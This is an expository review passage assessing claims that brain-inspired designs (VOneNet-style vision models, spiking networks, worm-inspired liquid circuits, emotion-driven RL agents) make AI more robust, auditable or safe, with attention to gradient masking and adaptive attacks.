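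Without adversarial training, the network scored about 72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it scored about 48%, five points above the best previous defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they altered pictures to fool the network, the alterations often looked to people like the object it wrongly named, which suggested that it relied on features that people use.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its published code and got similar though slightly lower scores under AutoAttack, 61.8% and 47.9%. To check whether the original attack was reliable, they ran it on a version of the network modified so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example close by. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so it cannot establish that a network has none.

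The gradients were poor because the random shifts and noise made them differ from one run to the next, and the voting rule made the loss change abruptly as the picture changed. Zhang and colleagues designed an adaptive test that averaged over the randomness and computed most of its changes to the pictures on a version of the network that replaced the voting rule with a simple average. In their corrected results, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. They used only 100 pictures from each dataset, so these figures could be off by several percentage points.

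The results needed correcting because the first version of the test had a bug. It attacked each picture in up to 20 rounds, and every round was supposed to keep the picture within 8/255 of the original, but each round measured that limit from the previous round's output. The change reached nearly 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20, enough to obscure the picture with noise. The published scores of 3.5% and 0.3% therefore overstated the failure.

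Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two creators, found the bug in December 2024, when he could not reproduce the attack with his own code. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it within days. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents the error and gives a preliminary score of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network under a properly limited attack.

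The correction matters, but the claim that the defence matches adversarially trained networks still fails. On CIFAR-10, the defence does about as well as a program that always gives the same answer. Such a program would score 1% on CIFAR-100, so 13.6% or even 20% there shows real resistance, though it is far below the roughly 43% of the best earlier defence.

Fort also questions what a successful attack means. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two pictures that had fooled the network, a house labelled as a road and a sea labelled as a mountain. Given a short list of categories, most people chose the network's answer. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in a tiny photograph, some of the network's errors are reasonable, and the standard test is slightly unfair to every defence. But two hand-picked pictures and a short list of answers do not show how often this happens,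 and adversarially trained networks score far better on the same test.

### Smaller gains that passed the checks

The defence in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) did not rely on a faulty test. It imitates the retina, which samples the centre of the visual field much more densely than the edges. The network resamples each picture in this way around five points and averages the results. Against small changes, up to about five brightness steps per pixel, this and a related model of the cortex improved accuracy by between 0 and 30 percentage points, depending on the attack. The retinal version did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and on ImageNet it was 1.6 points more accurate than the best comparison network.

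Reddy and colleagues also looked for signs of gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero when the changes to the pictures were effectively unlimited, as it should. Multi-step attacks did more damage than single-step attacks, and attacks that used the network's own gradients did more damage than attacks transferred from another network. A control network that resampled the pictures evenly was less robust than the ordinary networks, so the benefit came from the uneven sampling copied from the retina.

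The gains disappeared for larger changes, and on CIFAR-10 both models were less robust than an adversarially trained network. Most of the experiments used only ten hand-picked categories. The claim that retinal sampling helps against small changes held up in its original setting and has better support than the more ambitious claims.

Machiraju and colleagues likewise concluded in their review that noise and feedback connections, which carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones, clearly improve robustness. They added that it was very hard to tell how much any one component contributed, because the seven studies used such different attacks and datasets.

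### Retinas and flies in 2026

Their checklist for gradient masking is useful for assessing a newer claim. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the electrical links between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina. Each simulated cell pulls its neighbours' voltages towards its own, which smooths out fine noise before the image reaches an ordinary network. With this filter and training on noisy images, three networks scored between 69% and 85% under PGD, close to their accuracy without an attack.

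With the noisy training, two of the three networks scored higher under PGD than under the one-step fast gradient sign method, by about six and seven points. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as an attack with one, so this result is the first warning sign on the checklist. Without the noisy training, all three networks did worse under PGD, as expected, so the warning applies to the best scores. Yue and colleagues also report that the advantage disappears if training gradients can pass through the filter, which they suggest may be why the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. Gradient masking is another possible explanation. An adaptive test by an outside team could distinguish the two, but none seems to have appeared yet.

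Other recent work suggests that copying one stage of the brain may not make the rest of a network more brain-like. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines how straight a path a network's internal activity follows as a video plays. In most of the biologically inspired models, the path got straighter from layer to layer. In a network with VOneNet's V1 model at the front, it became more curved in the later layers. Adversarial training, which has no obvious counterpart in the brain, produced straighter paths.

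The most thorough control is in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which tested a network of 45,669 simulated neurons with wiring taken from a real fly's visual system. The network had to tell whether an approaching object would hit or miss the observer, and the attack changed the pattern on the object's surface. The researchers compared the network with two controls that had the same types of neuron but lacked the fly's detailed wiring. One control had as many connections as the fly network, about 1.5 million.

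The fly network coped well with flicker and other common disturbances, but its accuracy collapsed under adversarial attack. The control networks were more robust on almost every test, so the results did not support the claim that a fly's wiring makes a network harder to fool. The fly network did need up to 100,000 times less computation than conventional motion-detection software. This seems to be because it has few connections, since the control with equally few was also very efficient for its robustness.

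Garcia-Duran and colleagues also found that the attack exploited a motion illusion. If a moving pattern swaps light and dark from one frame to the next, flies, macaques and people see it move backwards. This illusion also disrupted the fly network, and the adversarial patterns disturbed its motion detectors in the same way. Patterns designed only to reverse the motion signal in the picture, without using the network, fooled it too. The researchers therefore offer, as a hypothesis for biologists to test, that real flies may be open to the same attack.

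## Spiking neural networks and the claim of inherent robustness

VOneNet and its relatives copied the anatomy of the visual system but kept the ordinary units of deep learning, which pass on numbers such as 0.37. The units of a spiking neural network instead send brief all-or-nothing pulses over time, as neurons do, and some researchers have claimed that this makes the network harder to fool.

Spiking networks belong to neuromorphic computing, the attempt to build computers modeled on the brain. Carver Mead coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s, according to *Neuromorphic Photonics Circuits*. In a neuromorphic computer, the artificial neurons and their connections handle both memory and processing, which an ordinary computer keeps separate. Researchers run spiking networks on special chips, such as Intel's Loihi, or simulate them on ordinary computers.

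The main selling point of spiking networks is low energy use, because a silent unit draws very little power. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which a spiking network used 102 millijoules to classify a small colour photograph and a conventional network used 1,035. This does not show that spiking networks are robust, since a more efficient network may be just as easy to fool.

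### A leaky unit at work

Most of these networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It keeps a running total, called the membrane potential after the voltage of a real neuron:

V(t+1) = λV(t) + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if input i sends a pulse at time t and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that input. The leak factor λ is the share of the old potential that survives each step. When V reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse of its own and V goes back to zero. (In some versions V drops by the amount of the threshold instead.)

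Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the unit has two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.3.

| Time step | Input pulses | Left after the leak | Added | New potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | none |
| 2 | B | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.84 | none |
| 3 | none | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | none |
| 4 | A | 0.68 | 0.6 | 1.28 | pulse, then back to 0 |

The outputs in the last column make training difficult. At step 2 the potential is 0.84 and the output is 0, and the output would still be 0 if the potential were 0.85. The slope of the output is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Training works backwards through the network, multiplying the slopes of successive units, so these zeros make the gradient zero.

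Engineers get round this with a surrogate gradient. The units pulse normally when the network runs, but when the computer works backwards it pretends that each unit has the slope of a smooth curve. One popular choice, derived from the arctangent function, is

slope ≈ 1/(1 + π²(V − θ)²)

where θ is the threshold. This gives 0.80 for the potential of 0.84 at step 2 and 0.39 for the 0.60 at step 1, so units close to pulsing get most of the adjustment. Many other curves train a network about as well.

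An attacker also needs a gradient and has to approximate one in the same way. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that most of the gradient vanishes if the curve used to approximate it is too sharp, while a curve that is too flat gives a gradient that no longer reflects how the network's error changes. In both cases, gradient masking again makes the attack fail, so the network looks robust.

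### The claim of 2020

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, gave two reasons why spiking networks should resist attack. One is the Poisson coding their networks used for input, in which each pixel sends a pulse at each time step with a probability equal to its brightness. Over 100 steps, a pixel with a brightness of 0.50 sends about 50 pulses. An attacker who brightens it by 8/255, the usual limit, raises the expected number to 53, but chance alone moves the count by about 5 either way. This noise makes the change hard to detect in a single pixel, though such changes can still add up across a whole picture.

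The other reason for the robustness is that the units leak. When Sharmin and colleagues passed a clean and an attacked image through leaky units, the difference between the two shrank from 0.6 to 0.3, while ReLU units passed it on unchanged. More leak seemed to help further, since lowering the leak factor λ from about 0.99 to 0.95, which makes the units leak more, raised accuracy under attack by 3 to 6 percentage points.

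The study compared three versions of each network: an ordinary network, a spiking network converted from it, and a converted network trained further with surrogate gradients. On unaltered pictures, the further-trained version was 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, with changes to the pictures limited to 8/255. The attacker computed these changes using either the target network itself or a separately trained ordinary network.

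| Design and pictures | Attack computed on | Ordinary (%) | Converted spiking (%) | Trained spiking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | the target | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | another network | 9.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | the target | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | another network | 41.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | the target | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
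| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | another network | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

The trained spiking networks did best in five of the six rows, but the margins are small for a property described as inherent. The converted networks gained nothing, which Sharmin and colleagues attribute to the random pulses averaging out over these networks' much longer runs. The converted network did best in a second set of PGD results (4.7%, 11.6% and 9.7%), which appears to come from the same test as the second row.

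Sharmin and colleagues' own data also suggest that the attacks on spiking networks were weak. They computed one single-step attack on an ordinary network and another on a spiking network, then tried both on a second spiking network. Its accuracy was 21.5% under the attack from the ordinary network and 32.9% under the attack from the spiking one. An attack computed on a network of the target's own kind should normally do more damage, so the surrogate gradient used for spiking networks probably gave poor attack directions. If so, the results for attacks computed on the target itself overstate the spiking networks' robustness. Sharmin and colleagues limited their conclusion to gradient-based attacks on the designs and images they tested, and called for more varied attacks.

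### Seven ways to attack one network

Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of surrogate affects an attack's success. They tried seven curves for the attacker to use when working backwards, without changing the trained networks. On one spiking network trained on CIFAR-10, an attack using the fast sigmoid curve fooled the network on 17.4% of the pictures it had classified correctly, while the same attack using the arctangent curve fooled it on 94.6%. A researcher who used only the fast sigmoid could have reported that the network was very robust.

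No curve was reliably the best. A piecewise exponential curve was among the worst on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on ImageNet, where it reached 100%. The choice of curve also mattered for networks with adversarial training. One of them, trained on CIFAR-100 with a method designed for spiking networks, lost 26.2% of its correct answers under attack with the weakest curve and 95.9% with the strongest. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 used a defence taken from ordinary networks. The strongest attack still fooled it on 56% of the pictures, and it classified only 66.8% of unaltered ones correctly.

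Later attacks depended less on a lucky choice of surrogate. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) calculates gradients from how often each unit spikes. It compared different leak settings with ordinary networks and concluded that leaky units "cannot provide strong enough security", which contradicts half of the 2020 explanation. The 2025 attack fits the surrogate curve to the distribution of potentials in the target network. It succeeded on every ImageNet image tested, without knowledge of which surrogate the network's developers had used. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also adapts the sharpness of the curve, because vanishing gradients make the usual tests of spiking networks unreliable.

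The training rule can also distort the gradient and make a network look more robust than it is. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, studied more brain-like rules that send error signals back through fixed random connections. Networks trained this way looked robust when the attacker used those same random connections to compute the attack. Lin and Sengupta then copied the weights into a network with ordinary backward connections, computed the attack there, and did far more damage. The method also worked on networks without spikes, so spiking was not needed to produce the false appearance of robustness.

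### Sparse or masked?

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, argue that some spiking networks are robust without an added defence. They trained SEW-ResNet models without one and attacked them with seven-step PGD. The largest model kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 22.7% for a spiking network that used a specialised form of adversarial training.

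Luu and Luu attribute the robustness to sparse gradients, in which many elements are exactly zero. On this view, the network really does ignore small changes to many of its inputs, so an attacker has fewer useful changes to make. To rule out masking, they measured the overall size of the gradients and found it stable. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small patch of the picture, so the other values get a gradient of zero, while average pooling spreads the gradient over the whole patch. The switch lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.7 to 8.6 points in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

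The swap is a good experiment, but both readings predict its result. Denser gradients should make attacks more successful whether sparse gradients make a network robust or only hide the way to an adversarial example. The size of the gradients does not settle the matter either, since a surrogate always supplies values of a reasonable size, and an attack depends on whether they point the right way. Luu and Luu suspect that masking may have affected some of the one-step results. They also ask for stronger attacks on networks with gradients so sparse that conventional attacks "become ineffective".

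Their networks were also poor classifiers. The largest classified only 38.9% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, against roughly 70% for the defended networks in the comparison. Xu and colleagues had attacked the 18-layer version of the same design, also undefended, at almost the same limit. With the arctangent curve, they fooled it on 92.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures it had recognised. In Luu and Luu's test, the network still classified nearly half of the recognised pictures correctly after the attack. The two teams trained their networks differently and turned pictures into input differently, so the results are not exactly comparable, but Luu and Luu's weaker attack is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

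Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, start from the opposite premise, that spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients are fragile. Their undefended network classified 71.42% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack in common use, cut that to 5.92%, and seven steps of PGD cut it to 0.18%. They attribute this to neurons with potentials near the firing threshold, because a small perturbation makes such a neuron fire or fall silent, and the change spreads through later layers.

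Their remedy adds random noise to the units and a penalty that keeps potentials away from the threshold, which also makes the gradients sparser. The penalty resembles the one Nayebi and Ganguli used to push units into their flat regions, and it deserves the same suspicion. A larger network with this defence kept 71.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack with a random start, but only 0.45% after 40 steps of PGD.

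In *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) then retrained that network and attacked it using a set of surrogates, reporting the strongest attack each time. The 71.4% fell to 0.18%. A defence that deliberately makes gradients sparse dropped below 1% on the same design, though it kept 8% to 12% on a smaller one. The retrained networks ran for eight time steps instead of four, which may account for part of the change. Even so, this is the best evidence that much of the protection attributed to sparse gradients is masking.

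### What random pulses buy

In their October 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues also separate the two halves of the 2020 explanation. Many recent spiking networks use direct coding, which feeds in each pixel's exact brightness at every step. Liu and colleagues compared this with Poisson coding and with a compromise they devised, which rounds each pixel at random to one of two neighbouring levels. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.5 four times out of five and 1 otherwise. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10.

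| Input coding | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps | PGD computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Random rounding | 87.4 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 62.7 |
| Poisson | 81.7 | 14.7 | 29.1 | 62.9 |

All three networks use leaky spiking units, but with direct coding those units provide no protection. As the input becomes more random, protection increases but accuracy on unaltered images falls. On CIFAR-100, Poisson coding reduced that accuracy from 73.4% to 54.1%.

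The protection may also be smaller than it looks. As with VOneNet's noise, the usually stronger attack (here Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size) did less damage than plain PGD. An attack that averages over many draws of the pulses could lower the figures further.

Any network can also use randomness. A decisive test would compare the spiking network with an ordinary network that has the same layers, receives the same random pulses as input and is equally accurate on unaltered pictures. Sharmin and colleagues ran part of this comparison with an ordinary network that received coarsely rounded pixels, but the rounding was not random. The test should attack both networks with many surrogates, averaging over the randomness, and with a search that uses only the networks' answers, not gradients. If Luu and Luu's sparse networks still kept more of their correct answers than the ordinary network,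 the explanation based on sparsity would be right. If the search found an adversarial example close to nearly every picture, the gradients had only made those examples harder to find.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) renewed the hope that spiking makes networks more robust with *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks*, published in *Nature Communications*. But the claim that spiking units make a network inherently robust failed. Under strong attacks, the accuracy of several undefended spiking networks fell to zero or close to it, leaving little or no room for an advantage over ordinary networks. The narrower claim for random pulse coding held up only in the original setting of small images and gradient-based attacks, and with a loss of ordinary accuracy that the 2020 results barely showed.

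## Worm-inspired circuits and the claim of auditability

The nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* mostly signal through voltages that rise and fall smoothly, rather than the all-or-nothing pulses that spiking networks imitate. In October 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues reported in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* that a circuit of 19 neurons, loosely modelled on this nervous system, could steer a car. They claimed that people could understand such a small controller, which would make it safer than the usual black box. In *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved, Hasani said that the team could identify every cell's role in any driving decision, and that this was impossible in larger models.

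### From a touch reflex to a steering wheel

When something touches a worm, sensory neurons send a signal to interneurons, which combine it with other signals. Command neurons then determine whether the worm moves forwards or backwards, and motor neurons drive the muscles. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) had already used this reflex as a model for robot controllers.

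The driving circuit has the same four layers. Sensory inputs describing the road feed 12 interneurons, which pick out the relevant features. Six command neurons, connected in loops to retain recent information, determine the response, and a single motor neuron outputs the steering command. Most of the possible connections are missing, as in the worm, where *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) puts the missing share at close to 90%. The designers borrowed only this general pattern, whereas the builders of the fly-vision network copied the animal's actual connections.

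Each neuron follows the liquid time-constant equation:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f × (A − x)

Here x is the neuron's state, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. The first term is a leak that pulls x back to zero, more slowly when the time constant τ is larger. The second term pulls x towards a level A, with a strength f that depends on the neuron's inputs and on the state of the neurons connected to it.

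Suppose τ is one second and A is 1. With no input, f is 0 and the state loses about 63% of its value every second. If strong input raises f to 3, the state moves toward 0.75, where the pull and the leak balance, and covers about 63% of the distance in a quarter of a second. The input therefore changes both the value the state approaches and how quickly it approaches it. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf), and the designers call it liquid because it varies with the input. The time constant is fixed in an older design, the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN).

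In *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) describe the equation as only loosely related to models of neurons in small animals. They also prove that a neuron's state stays within fixed bounds however large its inputs grow. In the example, x stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there. This is useful in a controller because a faulty sensor cannot make the steering signal grow without limit. But the bounds still allow a hard turn into a wall, so the proof does not show that the car will drive safely.

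### Keeping a car in its lane

The circuit received its input from an ordinary convolutional network, which first processed the camera image. According to Grosu's *Neural circuit policies*, a summary of a talk by one of the team, 32 features from the image reach the output through 19 neurons and 253 synapses. The team trained both parts together to imitate human drivers, using many hours of video from the Boston area. For comparison, it also trained a purely convolutional network, a CT-RNN with 64 neurons, and a 64-unit LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard network for sequential data.

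Press coverage emphasized the difference in size, but some of the reported ratios look wrong. Yuan (2020), writing for the technology site Synced, reported that the whole system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, which is plausible because it implies a network of about 4.7 million parameters. Yuan also reported that the control circuit was 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN and 970 times sparser than the LSTM. If those networks received the same 32 features, a fully connected CT-RNN would have 64 × (64 + 32) = 6,144 connections, and an LSTM, which needs four such sets, would have 24,576. These are about 24 and 97 times the circuit's 253 connections, so both ratios appear to be ten times too high.

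The team also put the networks in a real car, added noise to the camera images and counted crashes. Lechner said that the noise became "an insurmountable problem" for the other networks, while the worm-inspired one resisted it strongly. But the tests took place on a private track with no lane markings and narrower roads than public ones. None of the models trained on public roads drove well there, so the team retrained every model on recordings of a person driving that track. The team also chose by hand which stage of each model's training to test, which leaves room for unintended favouritism.

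### Which ingredient helped?

In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024), Farsang, Lechner and colleagues later separated the worm-like wiring from the liquid neurons. They trained networks with each combination of wiring and neuron type on recordings of summer and winter driving, then tested them on 125 drives per season in a simulator built from real footage. A crash means the car left the road. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the road's actual curvature and the network's prediction, so lower is better.

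| Neurons | Wiring | Number of neurons | Parameters | Error | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | worm-like | 19 | 1,833 | 0.173 | none, even with moderate noise |
| Liquid | all-to-all | 19 | 6,365 | 0.200 | none, even with moderate noise |
| CT-RNN | worm-like | 19 | 482 | 0.174 | none, even with moderate noise |
| CT-RNN | worm-like | 64 | 1,828 | 0.163 | none, even with moderate noise |
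| CT-RNN | all-to-all | 64 | 8,320 | 0.219 | in winter without noise, in both seasons with it |

Either the worm-like wiring or the liquid neurons were enough to keep the car on the road. The only network that crashed had neither, and was a design the 2020 study had used as a comparison. The two 64-neuron networks provide a fairly well-matched test of the wiring, and the one with the worm-like pattern did better. But Farsang and colleagues did not test a network with equally few connections placed at random, so the benefit may come from having fewer connections, whatever their arrangement. The liquid neurons made less difference, though they did better on sharp bends.

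Random noise is also a much milder test than an adversarial attack. The claim that worm-inspired circuits resist noise held up only in the original lane-keeping setting.

### What an inspector could see

"Auditable" suggests that an inspector could examine the controller before anyone relied on it and find out how it might fail. Neither of the team's two main kinds of evidence shows that this is possible.

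One piece of evidence was a set of attention maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the result. Hasani reported that the network attended to the kerb and the horizon, as a sensible driver would. In the 2024 study, which used the same kind of evidence, the researchers computed these maps from the convolutional network. The maps therefore show which parts of the picture affect that network, and give no direct information about the 19 neurons. The 19-neuron circuit can still influence the maps, because both parts learn together and the same convolutional design may develop differently with a different controller. That is a reason to prefer one controller over another, but it does not make the convolutional network interpretable.

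The image network also makes up nearly all of the system. Lechner gave the total as 75,000 trainable parameters. The counts in the 2024 study imply four parameters for each liquid synapse and three for each neuron. At that rate, the 2020 circuit had 4 × 253 + 3 × 19 = 1,069 parameters, or 1.4% of the total. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, another version of the press release, the image network selects the important parts of the picture. Alexander Amini, a member of the team, nevertheless said in the same release that it had "nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle". If the image network fails to register a lorry parked across the lane, an inspector can read all 253 synapses in the circuit and find nothing wrong.

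The other evidence came from plotting each neuron's activity along the car's route to see which neurons responded to left turns, right turns or straight road. The 2024 study turned this into a score, the average strength of the correlation between the neurons' activity and the road's curvature. Such plots can help an engineer understand a circuit. But the network's task is to predict curvature, so any neuron close to the output should track it, and a circuit with few neurons has few that are far from the output. An engineer also can't tell from a high score what the circuit will do on a road where its prediction is wrong.

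The team's other analyses measured how smoothly the networks' outputs changed and how much noise altered the attention maps. In this work, no inspector studied a circuit, predicted where the car would leave the road, and then checked the prediction. The researchers also did not report repairing any fault they had found by reading the neurons. On this evidence, the claim that the circuit makes a driving system auditable was never tested. A convincing test would give one group of engineers the circuit and another group only the driving records, then compare how many failures each group predicted. Later work on drones has the same gaps. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies* describes controllers that fly to a goal and avoid moving obstacles, and argues that people can interpret them neuron by neuron because there are so few neurons. Having few neurons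 makes an audit easier to attempt, but doesn't show whether the audit would catch anything.

### Proof without reading the neurons

A mathematical proof can also provide assurance, without anyone having to understand individual neurons. Quan, Kim and Chung (2023) took this approach with an ordinary recurrent network in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*. They replaced the network's curved responses with simpler bounds guaranteed to contain them, and proved that the steering would remain stable even if the car's speed was uncertain. They then calculated an outer boundary around all the states the system could reach. If the car stays in its lane in every state inside that boundary, the controller is safe under the proof's assumptions.

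A circuit with 19 neurons and bounded states is a good candidate for this kind of analysis, and the 2018 forerunner cites a study that applied a related method to the worm's tap-withdrawal reflex. But a proof about the circuit alone would cover only the step from 32 features to a steering command. It would have to assume that the features describe the road correctly, which is often the most doubtful assumption in a camera-driven car.

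### From worms to language models

In 2023 Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Daniela Rus, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, founded Liquid AI to build general-purpose AI. Hasani made the safety claim for the company's work too. MIT News, summarising a TechCrunch report on the launch, quotes him as saying that the accountability and safety of large models were "of paramount importance" and that the company's models were more reliable and explainable.

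Liquid AI's first language models had between 1.3 and 40.3 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Liquid Foundation Models*, the company wrote that it could analyse the models with classical signal-processing methods and probe their behaviour down to their internals. The announcement supported its performance claims with long tables of benchmark scores, but gave no example of such an analysis.

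The worm-inspired design had already begun to change. Computing a liquid neuron's state is slow because it takes many small time steps. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) describes a successor, CfC, which replaces these steps with a formula that directly approximates the state at any later moment. Speed mattered even more for language models meant to run on phones.

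For its second generation, the company used an automated search to choose the architecture. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists CfC and another liquid design, Liquid-S4, among the candidate parts. The search scored each candidate network on more than 50 tests of ability and on its speed and memory use on real devices, but not on legibility. It repeatedly selected two other parts, and the released models contain no liquid units. Adding further kinds of sequence-processing unit did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

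Most of the chosen layers are gated short convolutions. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, h. For each token, the layer computes

output = W(C × conv(B × h′))

where h′, B and C are three lists calculated from h, and W is a final set of weights. B controls how much of each number enters the layer. The convolution then mixes the token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it, and C controls how much of the result comes out. The remaining layers use attention, the standard mechanism that lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text. The largest conventional model in the report, with 2.6 billion parameters, has 22 convolution layers and 8 attention layers.

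The latest models follow the same recipe. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a model with 13 convolution layers, which now cover seven tokens at a time, 5 layers of attention limited to the nearest 256 tokens, and 6 layers of full attention. The differential equation, the variable time constant and the four layers of worm-like neurons are gone. The only part of the liquid neuron that remains is the idea that the input should control how strongly signals pass, which LSTMs already had in the 1990s. Liquid AI's *Liquid Labs* still traces the company's models to liquid neural networks, which is accurate as a history of the people and their research but not as a description of the architecture.

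The safety claim has faded too. Amini's web page *Entrepreneurship* gives Liquid AI's mission as building systems that are "highly aligned, and trustworthy", and the company now writes that deployed systems should "improve safely after they ship". Neither of these general aims depends on a person being able to read the network. The company promotes LFM3 for its abilities, speed and how easily customers can adapt it.

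An inspector who spent one second on each parameter would finish the 2020 control circuit in about 18 minutes, but would need about 760 years for the 24-billion-parameter model in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026). The larger model does write out a chain of thought that an inspector can read, but so do other companies' reasoning models, which don't use worm-inspired designs. No one has tested whether the legibility claimed for the 19-neuron circuit would hold at this size, because Liquid AI's architecture search rejected the liquid units on quality and speed.

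## Fear, guilt and empathy in small learning agents

The case for worm-inspired circuits was that people could read them. Other researchers have tried to give machines motives for behaving safely, such as fear of an accident, guilt after causing harm, or distress at another agent's hunger. Most of their agents are small programs that learn in simple simulated worlds, where an emotion is usually a number that changes the reward. Engineers can already change the reward by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the agent does something bad, so an emotion modelled on biology is worth having only if it works better than that penalty.

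### Agents with drives

In 1962 the psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on the fungus it finds there. He used it to think about how people behave when they have to look after themselves while doing a job. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1967 that a mind that works on one thing at a time needs a way to drop it when something more urgent comes up, and that emotion provides this interrupt.

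In Steve Grand's computer game Creatures (1996), players raised furry animals with small neural networks and a simulated body chemistry. The animals had drives such as hunger and pain, and learned to repeat actions that reduced them. The Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gives simulated agents needs for energy and water, as well as for certainty, competence and company. In this theory, an emotion is a change in how the agent thinks. For example, an agent with an urgent need plans less carefully. Toda, Simon and Dörner wanted to explain minds, and Grand wanted lifelike pets. None of them proposed drives as a way to make machines safer.

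Mark Waser's *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010) proposes a hierarchy with an unchanging top goal that is best for everyone, including machines. The lowest layers are reflex-like sensations and emotions that push the machine towards roughly correct behaviour. A related paper, Morgan Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, compares drives and needs as ways of describing the human motivational system that such a design would draw on. Nobody seems to have built and tested the hierarchy. The proposal also leaves the hardest part open, because somebody must find a goal that is best for everyone before emotions can enforce it.

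### Fear as an early warning

Learning agents can forget the dangers they have learned to avoid, a weakness that fear might cure. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the forgetting with a game in which a player on a hill steps left or right at each turn. Higher positions earn more reward, but a player who goes too far falls off and the episode ends. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It soon learned to keep away from the edge, but falls then disappeared from the recent experience it trained on, so it forgot about the edge and walked over it again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians every so often to remember that it shouldn't.

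Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few moves away. After each fall, the program adds the last few positions to a lasting store of dangerous ones and the earlier positions to a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both. The DQN then learns to predict

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward for the move, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action a′ from the next position, s′. F(s′) is the fear model's probability for that position, and λ sets how much fear counts.

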